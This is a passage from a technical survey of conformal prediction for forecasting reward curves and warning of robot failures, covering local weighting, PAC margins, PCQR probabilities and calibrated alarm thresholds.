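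Duchi compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 10,000 images for calibration and a 90% target. He picked ten random directions in the space of image features and, for each direction, measured coverage on the 20% of test images at each end. With a single threshold for all images, coverage varied substantially between these groups. The full method and the simpler one both stayed near 90%, with the full method slightly above it overall and the simpler one slightly below. The simpler method was about 8,000 times faster.

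The difference is larger with less data. In a simulation with 20 yes-or-no features, the simpler method covered too little, especially with fewer than about 20 calibration examples per feature. In another simulation, with five non-overlapping groups, the two methods performed about equally with 800 calibration examples, but with 100 the simpler one covered slightly too little within the groups.

Duchi suggests aiming for a lower miss rate to compensate. One of his corrections replaces α with (α − d/(2n)) / (1 − d/n). With 20 groups and 400 calibration rollouts, an operator who wants a miss rate of 10% would fit the coefficients for 7.9%. This worked well in his simulations, but he has no proof that it works in general.

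Another option is to hold back some calibration rollouts and use them to compute a single correction, which is added to every fitted margin. This restores marginal coverage but, as Duchi notes, does not guarantee coverage for the groups. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a version of BatchGCP that includes the new rollout in the regression before adding a common correction.

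Jung and colleagues also have a second algorithm, for what they call multivalid coverage, which requires correct coverage within each group at each value of the margin. For example, among all the lopsided battles that receive a small margin, about 90% of the curves should stay inside their bands. This would help an operator who trusts narrow bands more than wide ones, since it rules out a method that covers too little whenever its margin is small.

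These experiments predicted single numbers or image labels, not reward curves. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) predict the results of a policy, but only for one decision with one outcome, and their conditional coverage holds only in the limit of large samples. The guarantees for groups carry over to SQBox, but only experiments on rollouts can show how much narrower or wider its bands would become.

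### Giving nearby rollouts more weight

Groups have to be defined before the launch. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) instead builds a neighbourhood around the new starting state by giving more weight to calibration rollouts that began in similar states.

The weights come from a kernel H(s, s′), which is larger for more similar states. A box kernel is 1 if the distance between the states is at most h and 0 otherwise. A Gaussian kernel is exp(−distance²/2h²), which decreases gradually with distance. The bandwidth h sets the size of the neighbourhood.

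For a new starting state s, calibration rollout i gets the weight

wᵢ = H(sᵢ, s) / (H(s₁, s) + … + H(sₙ, s) + H(s, s)).

The new rollout gets the remaining weight, H(s, s) divided by the same sum. Its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The weighted quantile β(s) is the smallest score for which the weights of all scores no larger than it sum to at least 1−α. Suppose three calibration rollouts have scores 2, 3 and 5 with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the new rollout has the remaining 0.1. For α = 0.1, β(s) is 5. If the new rollout's weight were any higher, β(s) would be infinite. With equal weights, β(s) is the score at the usual rank.

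Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, warn that a small bandwidth reduces the effective sample size and can make the margin infinite. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², is roughly the number of equally weighted rollouts that would be as informative. The table gives it for 18 Blue units against 6 Red ones, using a Gaussian kernel, distance measured in units of either team, and calibration rollouts assumed to be spread evenly over the 96 combinations. The "wider" columns show how much the infinite score alone raises the margin for α = 0.1 and exponential scores.

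| Bandwidth h | Effective sample, 2,000 rollouts | Wider by | Effective sample, 250 rollouts | Wider by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1,145 | 0.5% | 143 | 4% |
| 2 units | 593 | 1% | 74 | 10% |
| 1 unit | 232 | 3% | 29 | 38% |
| 0.5 units | 51 | 14% | 6 | infinite |

With 2,000 rollouts, the commander can use a bandwidth of one unit with little downside. With 250, the same bandwidth makes the margin 38% larger, and a bandwidth of half a unit gives no finite band. A small effective sample also makes the margin less stable, as small Mondrian groups do.

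### What local weighting guarantees

Centring the weights on the new starting state breaks the symmetry that the rank argument depends on. Guan proved that the marginal coverage of this basic version can be arbitrarily low.

For example, suppose half of a robot's rollouts start at its charging station, where all scores are low. The other half are split evenly among twenty other starting situations, where all scores are high. Each of the twenty resembles the charging station but not the other nineteen. A rollout from one of the twenty then has mostly charging-station rollouts as neighbours, and only about 5% of the neighbouring scores are high, so the 90% margin is low and the curve leaves the band. A rollout from the charging station has all the other rollouts as neighbours, so its margin is high and the curve stays inside. Overall coverage is therefore about 50%.

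Guan corrects this by adjusting the level of the weighted quantile, which was originally 1−α. The corrected method has marginal coverage of at least 1−α without further assumptions, but coverage near a particular state still requires extra assumptions about the data.

A local guarantee is possible without such assumptions if the operator fixes the centre of the neighbourhood in advance. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show that the weighted quantile gives coverage of at least 1−α on average over starting states around that centre, with closer states given more weight. To get the same guarantee around a different centre, the operator has to recompute the whole band.

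Hore and Barber make this work for any new starting state by choosing the centre at random. Angelopoulos and colleagues also present the method.

1. Draw a random centre c close to the new starting state s, with probabilities given by the kernel.
2. Weight the calibration rollouts, and the new one, by how close their starting states are to c.
3. Take the weighted quantile as before.

In StarCraft, a simple kernel picks, with equal probability, either the battle itself or one of the four that differ from it by a single unit. Starting from 18 Blue units against 6 Red ones, it might draw 19 against 6. The method would then calibrate on rollouts of that battle and its four neighbors (18 or 20 against 6, and 19 against 5 or 7), about 104 of the 2,000 rollouts.

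For every possible centre c, the band contains the curve with probability at least 1−α, given that the method drew c. This probability is an average over all starting states from which the method could have drawn c, weighted by how often each state occurs and how likely it is to lead to c. Here, those five battles have equal weight. The commander's guarantee therefore applies to a mixture that includes 18 against 6, which is weaker than a guarantee for that battle alone. Averaging over all centres gives marginal coverage of at least 1−α.

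The same reasoning limits the miss rate in any region, even one chosen afterwards. If a battle in the region misses, the method must have drawn a centre inside the region or one unit away from it. For battles in which Blue leads by at least ten, the probability of drawing such a centre is 1.27 times the probability of the region. The miss rate there is therefore at most 12.7% for α = 0.1, compared with the 46% that marginal coverage would allow. For the single battle of 18 against 6, the limit is 48%, because centres near that battle mostly come from other battles. A region has to be large compared with the neighbourhood for the guarantee to be informative.

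A drawback of randomisation is that two commanders with the same calibration data and the same units can get different margins because they drew different centres. This difference may be hard to explain to someone deciding whether to attack.

### Which states are close?

Local methods need a distance between starting states, which is hard to choose even in the StarCraft example. The formula in the table above counts an extra Red unit as much as an extra Blue one, so 19 against 6 and 18 against 7 are equally close to 18 against 6. If the outcome depends mainly on Blue's lead, the best comparison is 19 against 7, which has the same lead, but the formula puts it further away than either. Marginal coverage holds whichever distance the commander picks, but with a poor choice the method averages over battles that have little in common.

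The breakfast robot's starting state includes its position in metres, its battery charge in per cent and the time of day. The policy determines whether a difference of ten metres matters as much as a difference of 10% in charge. The charge may hardly matter on most routes, but near the level at which the robot shuts down, a difference of 1% may decide the outcome.

Neighbours also become rare as the number of measurements grows. Suppose the starting states are spread evenly, and a neighbourhood spans 20% of the range of each measurement. With two measurements, it contains 4% of the rollouts, or 80 out of 2,000. With five, it contains fewer than one on average. To contain nine rollouts, it would have to span 58% of every range with ten measurements and 95% with a hundred, which is too wide to be local.

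Pixel-by-pixel distances are nearly useless for comparing camera images. If an image had 10,000 independent pixel values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random images would be about 141, with a standard deviation of only about 1. All the calibration images would be almost equally far away, so a bandwidth would include nearly all of them or nearly none. Real pixels depend on one another, which helps. But two photographs of the same path can still differ in most pixels because the camera moved slightly, and a cafeteria may look the same from across the campus whether it is open or locked.

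An operator can reduce the problem by measuring distance in a few learned features, or in the forecasts themselves. For example, two starting states could count as close if the quantile forests predict similar inner bands for them. The guarantees above still hold if the operator fixes this distance before opening the calibration data, but they then apply to averages over states with similar predicted bands. If the forests predict the same band for an easy battle and a hard one, both will get the same margin.

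## Does the guarantee hold for the calibration data one actually has?

The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but an operator draws one set, computes a margin from it and uses that margin until the next recalibration. If the calibration rollouts were unusually easy, the band is too narrow for every launch until then.

The company that sends out 1,000 robots with a 90% band can expect about 100 misses. If the band's coverage were exactly 90%, the standard deviation of the number of misses would be about 9. If the margin comes from 100 calibration rollouts, the standard deviation is about 31, because all the robots share the same error in the margin.

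### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The coverage of a given calibration set is the share of new rollouts whose scores are at most q, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. Its distribution can be found by replacing each score with its percentile among all the scores the policy could produce. If the scores are continuous, the percentile of a random rollout is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The coverage is the percentile of q, so it is distributed like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 100. The probability that it falls below 88%, for example, is the binomial probability that at least k of the n numbers are below 88.

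The resulting distribution is Beta(k, n+1−k), a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with mean k/(n+1). *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives this formula, and *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) states it in work on robot warning systems. Unlike the marginal guarantee, this result requires independent rollouts.

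For n = 500 and α = 0.1, k is 451 and the distribution is Beta(451, 50), with mean 0.900 and standard deviation 0.013. About 48% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage. The table compares this with other calibration set sizes, and its last row corresponds to the largest sets in the tamarisk experiments.

| Scores, n | Coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Sets below 90% | Sets below 88% | Sets below 85% |
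|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 45% | 23% | 5.5% |
| 500 | Beta(451, 50) | 90.0% | 1.3 points | 48% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 1,900 | Beta(1711, 190) | 90.0% | 0.7 points | 49% | 0.3% | practically none |

More calibration data makes the shortfalls smaller but not rarer. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. An operator can use the tail to plan how many rollouts to collect, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for control systems. A 90% band needs about 650 scores to have coverage of at least 88% in 95% of calibration sets, and about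 2,500 to have coverage of at least 89%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the spread in coverage on real data. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, calibrated it on many small sets of images and measured the coverage for each set. With 10 calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of the sets had coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% expected from the Beta distribution. With 200 images, no set had coverage below 85%, compared with an expected 1.5%.

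Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual claim, that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, depends on drawing a fresh calibration set before each round of use. A hospital that trusts this claim but calibrates only once could rely on far too few images, and someone who calibrates a robot on ten walks across the campus could make the same mistake. They also say that guarantees for a given calibration set become useful only with very large sets. That seems too pessimistic, since with 500 scores such a guarantee widens the intervals fairly little.

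*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that finite samples affect coverage experiments in two ways: the calibration set determines the true coverage, and a limited test set then measures it imprecisely. Even under the lenient criterion that Dietterich and Hostetler used, a method with exact marginal coverage should fail about a tenth of the time with their largest calibration sets and a third of the time with their smallest, or three or four times in 16 settings. SQBox's ten failures in StarCraft exceed that, but failures tend to cluster when settings share rollouts.

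### Taking a higher score

The remedy is to set the margin with a higher score than the usual rank gives. Let δ be the permitted probability of drawing a calibration set with too little coverage. A band has a PAC guarantee (probably approximately correct) if

P(coverage given the calibration set ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ.

The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. Classical statistics has long offered the same guarantee through tolerance regions. Vovk gives the exact condition for split conformal prediction. To meet it, one uses the (n−j)th smallest score, where j is the largest number such that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most j with probability δ or less.

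For n = 500 and α = δ = 0.1, j is 40. On average, 50 of the 500 calibration scores fall in the top 10% of the score distribution. The 460th smallest score is too low only if 40 or fewer fall there, which happens in 7.5% of calibration sets. The operator therefore uses the 460th score instead of the 451st. The table shows the effect of this change for α = δ = 0.1, and its last column assumes exponentially distributed scores.

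| Scores, n | Usual position | PAC position | Average coverage | Margin larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21 | 22 | 95.7% | 37% |
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 94.1% | 23% |
| 500 | 451 | 460 | 91.8% | 9% |
| 1,900 | 1,711 | 1,728 | 90.9% | 4% |

A finite band requires at least 22 scores here, compared with 9 for the marginal guarantee. For α = δ = 0.01, the minimums are 459 and 99.

Vovk also gives a simpler method, which runs ordinary split conformal prediction at the lower miss rate α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It is easy to compute but conservative. With 500 scores, it lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5.2% and selects the 475th smallest score, making the margin 29% larger than usual. For α = δ = 0.01, it needs more than 23,000 scores.

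Duchi proves a sharper bound, in which the coverage shortfall is roughly proportional to √(α(1−α)/n). This helps most when α is small. Suppose the margin of a 99% band is the 495th smallest of 500 scores. With 90% confidence, the simple formula guarantees coverage of at least 94%, Duchi's bound 97% and the exact binomial calculation 98%.

An operator who uses one margin for all starting states can use the binomial calculation and needs neither bound. Duchi's approach is more useful when the margins are fitted by regression on overlapping groups, because no such simple formula exists for them. He adds that full conformal prediction, which refits with the new case included, cannot provide guarantees of this type.

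### SBoxCI and SQBoxCI

Dietterich and Hostetler discovered the problem in a simulation. They drew between 200 and 6,400 numbers from a distribution with very heavy tails and estimated its quantiles with the usual conformal rank. The estimate was too low in about half of 1,000 trials. They write that a user can apply the method only once, so the interval will be too small roughly half of the time.

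They therefore replace β, the score that sets the margin, with an upper confidence limit on the same quantile, computed with Nyblom's 1992 method, which interpolates between neighbouring scores. The resulting versions of SBox and SQBox are called SBoxCI and SQBoxCI. In both, α also serves as δ, so a 99% band should reach its target coverage for 99% of calibration sets, and an 80% band for 80% of them. An operator who wants an 80% band and little risk of a bad calibration set would have to choose δ separately.

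Dietterich and Hostetler call this strategy heuristic. They do not explain why, but they support it only with simulations, whereas they prove theorems for SBox and SQBox. A proof would have been possible if they had used a whole rank instead of interpolating. The Vovk paper they cite for the impossibility of conditional coverage also contains the PAC result.

In the simulation, the confidence limit generally met its target, except for the 99% quantile with 200 or 400 numbers. No rank could have worked in those two cases, because even the largest number lies below the true 99% quantile with more than the permitted 1% probability. That probability is 13% with 200 numbers and 1.8% with 400.

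In StarCraft, the change raised the number of settings that reached the target from 6 to all 16. The margin was barely large enough in at least one of them. With α = 10% and 2,000 calibration rollouts, the miss rate averaged 10.2% across team sizes, although a PAC margin should lower it to about 9% on average. This setting passed because the criterion allows for error in the test sample.

For tamarisk, both versions reached the target in all 16 settings, and Dietterich and Hostetler prefer SQBox there because its bands are narrower. This is a weak reason to leave out the safety margin. If there are no ties, the coverage from a calibration set has the same Beta distribution in both problems, so without the margin a new tamarisk calibration set would have nearly an even chance of giving coverage below the target.

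In their simulations with 1,950 calibration scores, the safety margin widened the bands only slightly. At a correlation of 0.9 and α = 0.2, Bonferroni bands were 30% wider than SBoxCI bands and 33% wider than SBox bands, so the safety margin made the bands about 2% wider. For α = 0.01, the same calculation gives about 8%. They do not report this comparison for reward curves. SQBoxCI widens only the margin around the inner band, so the whole band widens by a smaller percentage than that margin does.

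### The coverage of a band and the probability of a crash

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows that a PAC guarantee does not establish how likely the robot is to crash, which an operator may want to know.

In their example, a rollout scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and there are only two calibration rollouts. At a suitable level, the conformal method predicts only "safe" unless both calibration rollouts were unsafe, in which case its prediction set contains both outcomes. The theorem guarantees, for instance, that the set has at least 10% coverage with probability at least 81%.

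Suppose the robot's true crash probability is 95%. There is a 90% chance that both calibration rollouts crash, in which case the prediction set contains both outcomes and is always right. Otherwise the method predicts "safe", which is right only 5% of the time. The theorem holds because the method usually makes an uninformative prediction. But whenever an operator sees "safe" and concludes, with 81% confidence, that the crash probability is at most 90%, the operator is wrong.

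Coppola and Mazo instead recommend using the number of crashes observed to calculate a binomial confidence interval, such as the one Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. After 3 crashes in 100 rollouts, for example, the 95% upper limit on the crash probability is 7.6%. Coppola and Mazo criticise three 2024 papers on the safety of robots and control systems for treating the conformal theorem as if it provided such a limit.

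The mistake is easy to make because the two calculations are closely related. Vovk explains that the conformal formula uses the number of misses expected at the chosen level, whereas the binomial limit uses the number observed. If an analyst sees 3 crashes and then picks the conformal level that allows exactly 3, the formula also gives 7.6%. That figure is valid as a binomial limit, but the conformal theorem does not justify it because the theorem requires a level fixed in advance. Some of the disputed safety figures may therefore be correct even though the argument for them is wrong.

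The binomial interval is also the right tool for checking a finished band's miss rate. If 50 of 500 fresh rollouts leave the band, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 12.5%.

### Calibrating on data from another policy

So far the calibration rollouts have come from the policy that the operator will launch. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) obtains a PAC guarantee from records of an older policy. A contextual bandit is a problem with a single decision, in which the policy observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The paper's method, PACOPP, has four steps.

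1. For each record, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would. Let B be the largest possible ratio.
2. Keep each record with probability equal to its ratio divided by B. The records that remain have the distribution that the new policy would have produced.
3. Fit quantile regressions on some of these records and compute scores on the rest.
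4. Set the margin with the score in position n−j, as above.

On average, the method keeps one record in B. If B is 4, it keeps about 500 of 2,000 records, so the margin has to be larger. If the operator has to estimate the old policy's probabilities, the miss rate may also exceed α by up to the average error in the ratios.

Wan and colleagues tested PACOPP in 1,000 simulations with 2,000 records each and a coverage target of 80%. An earlier method by Taufiq and colleagues, which also needs a model of the rewards, generally fell short because its model was wrong. PACOPP reached the target in most cases, and its intervals lengthened only moderately as δ fell from 50% to 1%.

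These results do not extend to reward curves. Wan and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. Over a 50-step rollout, the ratios would be multiplied together, which might leave very few records.

### Regions where the band still fails

A band can have the right coverage for its calibration set and still miss too often in one region of starting states. SQBoxCI produced the StarCraft bands whose misses clustered in lopsided battles. A larger common margin reduces the miss rate everywhere but leaves most of the difference between regions. With a PAC guarantee, the earlier limit on the miss rate in a region, α/P₀(G), now holds with probability 1−δ for the calibration set in hand and for all regions at once, but it is still 46% for the lopsided battles.

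The operator can give each group its own PAC margin. For the lopsided battles, with about 437 calibration rollouts and δ = 0.05, this means taking the 404th smallest score instead of the 395th. The miss rate for the group as a whole is then at most 10% with probability 95%.

Setting a separate margin for each of the 96 combinations of team sizes takes many more rollouts. With 21 rollouts per combination and the usual rank, an average of five or six combinations would have true coverage below 80%. To have a 90% probability of at least 90% coverage in all 96, the operator needs at least 65 rollouts per combination, or 6,240 in total. The marginal guarantee within each combination requires 864 in total.

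## Can the prediction be updated while the policy is running?

A band computed before launch does not change while the policy runs. In StarCraft, it has to allow for every possible number of Red reinforcements. By step 15 the commander knows how many arrived and could use a narrower forecast for the rest of the battle.

The operator can redraw the band at a step fixed in advance, such as step 15, using standard conformal prediction. They cut every rollout at that step, treat the state there as the starting state, and predict the remaining rewards. The calibration rollouts and the new one reached step 15 under the same policy, so they are exchangeable and the new band has the usual marginal guarantee. If the operator instead redraws the band whenever the robot seems to be in trouble, the guarantee holds only if the same rule decides where to cut the calibration rollouts.

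### A probability instead of a band

In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022), the user rather than the system chooses a target range for the final reward. At every step, the system estimates the probability, given the current state, that the final reward will land in that range, and it alerts the user if the probability drops below a level the user has chosen, such as 99%. Guyer and Dietterich call this an "autonomy contract". The alert could give a commander time to send reinforcements, or a river manager time to ask for a larger budget.

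If we knew the true distribution of the final reward, we could calculate the probability that it falls in a target range by subtraction. For example, if the reward has an 85% chance of being at most −20 and a 10% chance of being below −40, it has a 75% chance of landing between −40 and −20. Quantile forests can estimate this distribution but offer no finite-sample guarantee. Conformalized quantile regression offers one for its intervals, so an obvious idea is to start with the target range and search for the miss rate whose interval matches it.

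Guyer and Dietterich show with a counterexample that this can fail. Suppose that for the current state, the forest puts the 5%, 10%, 90% and 95% quantiles of the final reward at −50, −48, −22 and −20. On the calibration set, the raw 90% intervals are too wide, so the method moves both ends in by 1. The raw 80% intervals are too narrow, so it moves both ends out by 1. For this state, both corrected intervals run from −49 to −21, so it is unclear whether that range represents 80% or 90% coverage. The average coverages can still be 80% and 90% because the two intervals differ in other states. With a slightly larger correction, the 80% interval would be wider than the 90% one.

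The problem arises because the method adds a separate amount of reward for each miss rate. Guyer and Dietterich correct the probabilities instead, and call the result PCQR (probability-space conformalized quantile regression). Let F(y) be the estimated probability that the final reward is at most y, given the current state, and let Q(u) be the estimated quantile at level u, so Q is the inverse of F.

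1. For each calibration rollout, compute F(R), the position of the actual final reward R within its own forecast. A value of 0.93 means that the forecast gave a 93% probability to that reward or a lower one.
2. Take |F(R) − ½| as the score.
3. Find the score at the usual rank for miss rate α and call it q.
4. For the new rollout, report the interval from Q(½ − q) to Q(½ + q).

For a perfect forecaster and α = 0.2, q would be close to 0.4, and the interval would run from the 10% to the 90% quantile. For an overconfident forecaster, q might be 0.43, which would give an interval from the 7% to the 93% quantile. Calibration only determines which quantiles to use, and a larger q widens the interval in every state.

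This correction also adapts to the state better than SQBox's shared margin does. If the forecast for a river without tamarisks is narrow, moving from the 90% to the 93% quantile widens the interval only a little. But PCQR's interval can never include a reward that the forecast rules out. A quantile forest gives zero probability to anything beyond the training outcomes it has pooled, so several calibration rollouts could have a score of exactly ½. The proof assumes that F is continuous and strictly increasing and that no scores tie, but a forest's F is a step function. This matters most for small miss rates, where the interval depends on the extreme quantiles.

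### Reading the probability off the calibration set

The inverse method, PCQR⁻¹, replaces F(y) with a count:

F_cal(y) = (number of calibration rollouts with F(R) below F(y)) / (n+1) + 1/(2n+2).

The probability of the target range is F_cal at its upper end minus F_cal at its lower end, and the method reports it as an interval extending 1/(n+1) to either side. Suppose there are 99 calibration rollouts, the target runs from −40 to −20, and the forest gives F(−40) = 0.10 and F(−20) = 0.85, for an uncorrected probability of 75%. If 14 calibration rollouts have values below 0.10 and 80 have values below 0.85, then F_cal is 0.145 at the lower end and 0.805 at the upper end. The corrected probability is 66%, reported as 65% to 67%.

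The rank argument guarantees that F_cal, evaluated at the actual final reward, is at most 0.3 in about 30% of rollouts, and the same holds for every other level. The error in these percentages is at most 1/(2n+2) with n calibration rollouts, or 0.02 percentage points when n is 2,500.

This guarantee does not hold for a particular target range. Suppose half of the breakfast robot's mornings are rainy. On rainy mornings the forecast spreads the final reward evenly between 0 and 20, but the actual rewards lie evenly between 0 and 10. On dry mornings the forecast spreads it evenly between 100 and 120, but the actual rewards lie evenly between 110 and 120. The rainy rewards fill the lower half of their forecasts and the dry rewards the upper half, so over all mornings the values F(R) are perfectly uniform and calibration changes almost nothing. A user who wants a reward of at least 10 then sees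 a probability of about 50% on every rainy morning, although the reward never reaches 10. Guyer and Dietterich state that the guarantee fails once one fixes the calibration data, the test case or the ends of the range. They correctly describe it as a property that any true distribution must have, but a bad forecast can have it too.

### How accurate the probabilities were

Guyer and Dietterich tested both methods on the tamarisk and StarCraft problems. For each problem, they randomly split 10,000 rollouts into 2,500 for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and they repeated this with five different partitions. They fitted a separate quantile forest at every time step to predict the remaining reward. The target range covered the middle 80% of the final rewards in the test set, and at each step they lowered both ends by the reward already earned.

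The 80% PCQR intervals computed at the start contained 80.3% of the final rewards in StarCraft and 79.9% in the tamarisk problem. The standard deviations of coverage across partitions were 1.07 and 0.79 percentage points, respectively. Random variation in the calibration and test samples would produce a standard deviation of about 0.98 points, so the coverage matched the theorem's guarantee.

To check the probabilities, they sorted the predictions from all time steps into 30 bins and compared each bin's average prediction with the share of rollouts that ended in the target range. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. For the lower of the two reported values, it was 0.013 in StarCraft and 0.004 in the tamarisk problem.

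These errors are small, but they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. In most tamarisk rollouts the running total settles within five steps. After that, the correct probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and easy to predict, and the average error includes all of those later steps. An operator who wants an alert when the probability falls below 99% also needs accurate probabilities near 99%, where an error of 0.013 exceeds the whole permitted risk of 1%. Guyer and Dietterich did not compare their probabilities with the forest's uncorrected ones, a baseline they leave to future work, so the experiments don't show how much the conformal step contributed.

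Forecasting from camera images is harder, because an image may not reveal the system's state. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) use recent images to predict the chance that a system will be safe a set number of steps later, for example, that a simulated racing car will still be on the track. They divide the predictions into bins and put a conformal limit on the calibration error in each bin. This partly addresses the rainy-morning problem, because the event is fixed and a bin of 50% forecasts that never came true would show a large calibration error. However, they obtain the limit by repeatedly resampling one validation set, so it covers further resamples of that set but not the error that comes from having only that set. They also found that, over long horizons, it was easier to predict well-calibrated chances than to predict safe or unsafe outright.

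### Checking at every step

The guarantee for PCQR⁻¹ applies to each time step separately, so false alarms add up over a rollout, just as misses do when separate intervals are joined into a strip. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 39%. Guyer and Dietterich say they would like a method whose probabilities are accurate at all steps simultaneously.

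Even perfect probabilities cause many unnecessary alarms when monitored continuously. Suppose the true probability of success starts at 99.9% and moves in small steps until the outcome is certain. It will fall to 99% in one rollout out of ten, and 99 out of 100 of those rollouts will still succeed. A user with a 99% contract would therefore get about a hundred alerts for every failure. These alerts follow the contract as written, but the user may have expected something else from it. In the tamarisk experiments, some probabilities also jumped briefly when a native tree died and the policy replanted it, because the total was close to one end of the target range.

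To limit false alarms, we can use one score for the whole rollout, as with bands. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a model estimates during the run how likely a robot is to fail, and an alarm sounds if the estimate exceeds a threshold that changes over time. The threshold is calibrated only on successful rollouts, so that a new successful rollout stays below it at every step with probability 1−α. This limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to α. *SAFECAST* (2026) sets its threshold in a similar way for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) does too, and it also learns the warning signal without failed runs, which helps when failures are hard to collect.

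This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm will catch. Even when it holds, most alarms can be false if failures are rare. With α = 5% and one failure per hundred runs, 1,000 runs could produce about 50 false alarms and at most 10 real ones.

### Alarms learned from a person who presses stop

A different calibration limits missed failures. Feldman and colleagues have a person watch runs of a policy and stop any that look unsafe. They record the state at each stop as an error state. During later runs, an alarm sounds if the current state is close enough to any recorded error state.

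To set the threshold, the method computes the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others and sorts these distances. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest distance. Feldman and colleagues prove that this needs no separate calibration set, which is useful when there are only 25 failures to learn from. The lowest miss rate the method can guarantee with 25 error states is 1/26, or about 3.8%.

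The alarm checks every state of a run, and although those states depend on one another, the guarantee covers the whole run. A run that becomes unsafe ends in an error state, which comes from the same distribution as the recorded error states, so the alarm sounds there with probability at least 80%. Checking the earlier states can only add alarms, so it cannot increase the number of missed failures. However, each extra check is another chance of a false alarm, and Feldman and colleagues give no bound on false alarms.

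The argument relies on each run stopping at its first failure. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo et al., 2022) guarantees a maximum miss rate over dangerous situations, for instance in driving. If a drive contained ten dangerous situations and the alarm missed each with an independent probability of 5%, about 40% of such drives would have at least one miss.

The chance that a run becomes unsafe without warning is at most the miss rate times the policy's failure rate. In one test, a quadcopter's planner did not know about four obstacles, and 52% of the demonstration flights crashed. With a miss rate of 20%, up to 10.4% of flights could then crash without warning. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system collided. Lowering the limit to 1% would require a miss rate of 1.9%, which takes at least 51 recorded crashes, or about 98 demonstration flights.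 A better policy crashes less often, so collecting that many crashes takes longer.

Feldman and colleagues cut false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one, rather than using the unsafe states alone. Using only the safe states did badly, because a new flight can begin far from every recorded one without being in danger. That planner was not a learned policy, but they also used labelled video to build an alarm for a policy that flies a quadcopter through a gate using camera images.

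A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets is particularly weak with so few failures. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that conformal failure predictors met their error limit on average, but many of those learned from individual data sets exceeded it. It recommends PAC-Bayes bounds, which also can give a guarantee for the data in hand, and calls reducing the share of bad conformal predictors "non-trivial". That is too pessimistic for a split conformal alarm. With 25 failures and a target miss rate of 20%, setting the threshold at the 23rd smallest score instead of the 21st keeps the chance that the alarm's true miss rate exceeds 20% below 10%, though it causes more false alarms.

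### Warnings that come early enough

Under Feldman and colleagues' guarantee, an alarm counts as a success even if it sounds only at the moment of the crash. They suggest either stopping runs early or marking the state several steps before each failure as the error state. With the second option, the alarm must sound at least that many steps before the failure to count.

Katz, Braimah and colleagues make this lead time part of the guarantee in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2026). They add a wrapper to a pretrained policy that warns of failures, and the user chooses how far ahead a warning must come. A failure without a warning that far ahead is "unpreempted". They prove that the rate of unpreempted failures stays below any threshold the user sets, for any policy, as long as the calibration and test runs are exchangeable.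 When they violated exchangeability in experiments, the rate rose only gradually.

The rank argument shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose an operator has 99 failed runs and any monitor that gives each state a risk value. For each run, the operator records the highest value that the monitor gave at least ten steps before the failure. If the alarm threshold is the fifth smallest of these 99 peaks, the probability that a new failed run doesn't reach it at least ten steps before failing is 5/100. The same 5% applies to a useless monitor, but its threshold will be so low that nearly every successful run sets off the alarm too.

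So whether a wrapper is worth having depends on its false-alarm rate. Katz and colleagues train their wrapper to keep this rate low. In processes with few states, where they could compute the lowest achievable rate, the wrapper came close to it. They also tested the training method in simulations of a walking humanoid and of a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. Computing the lowest achievable rate is impractical in these two, so the near-optimal result doesn't extend to them.

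Predicting failure further ahead is usually harder, since the signs are weaker. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which monitors language-model agents during a task, found that models trained to look further ahead warned earlier but did not consistently catch more failures. Models with no limit on how far ahead they looked warned earliest, but their warnings meant that the agent would fail eventually, not necessarily soon. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) argues for reporting detection and early warning separately, since a monitor can flag most failing responses while nearly all its alarms come too late to act on. It measures how many failing responses set off an alarm, whether the first alarm came before or after the failure began, and what share of healthy responses set one off.

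### One long run instead of many

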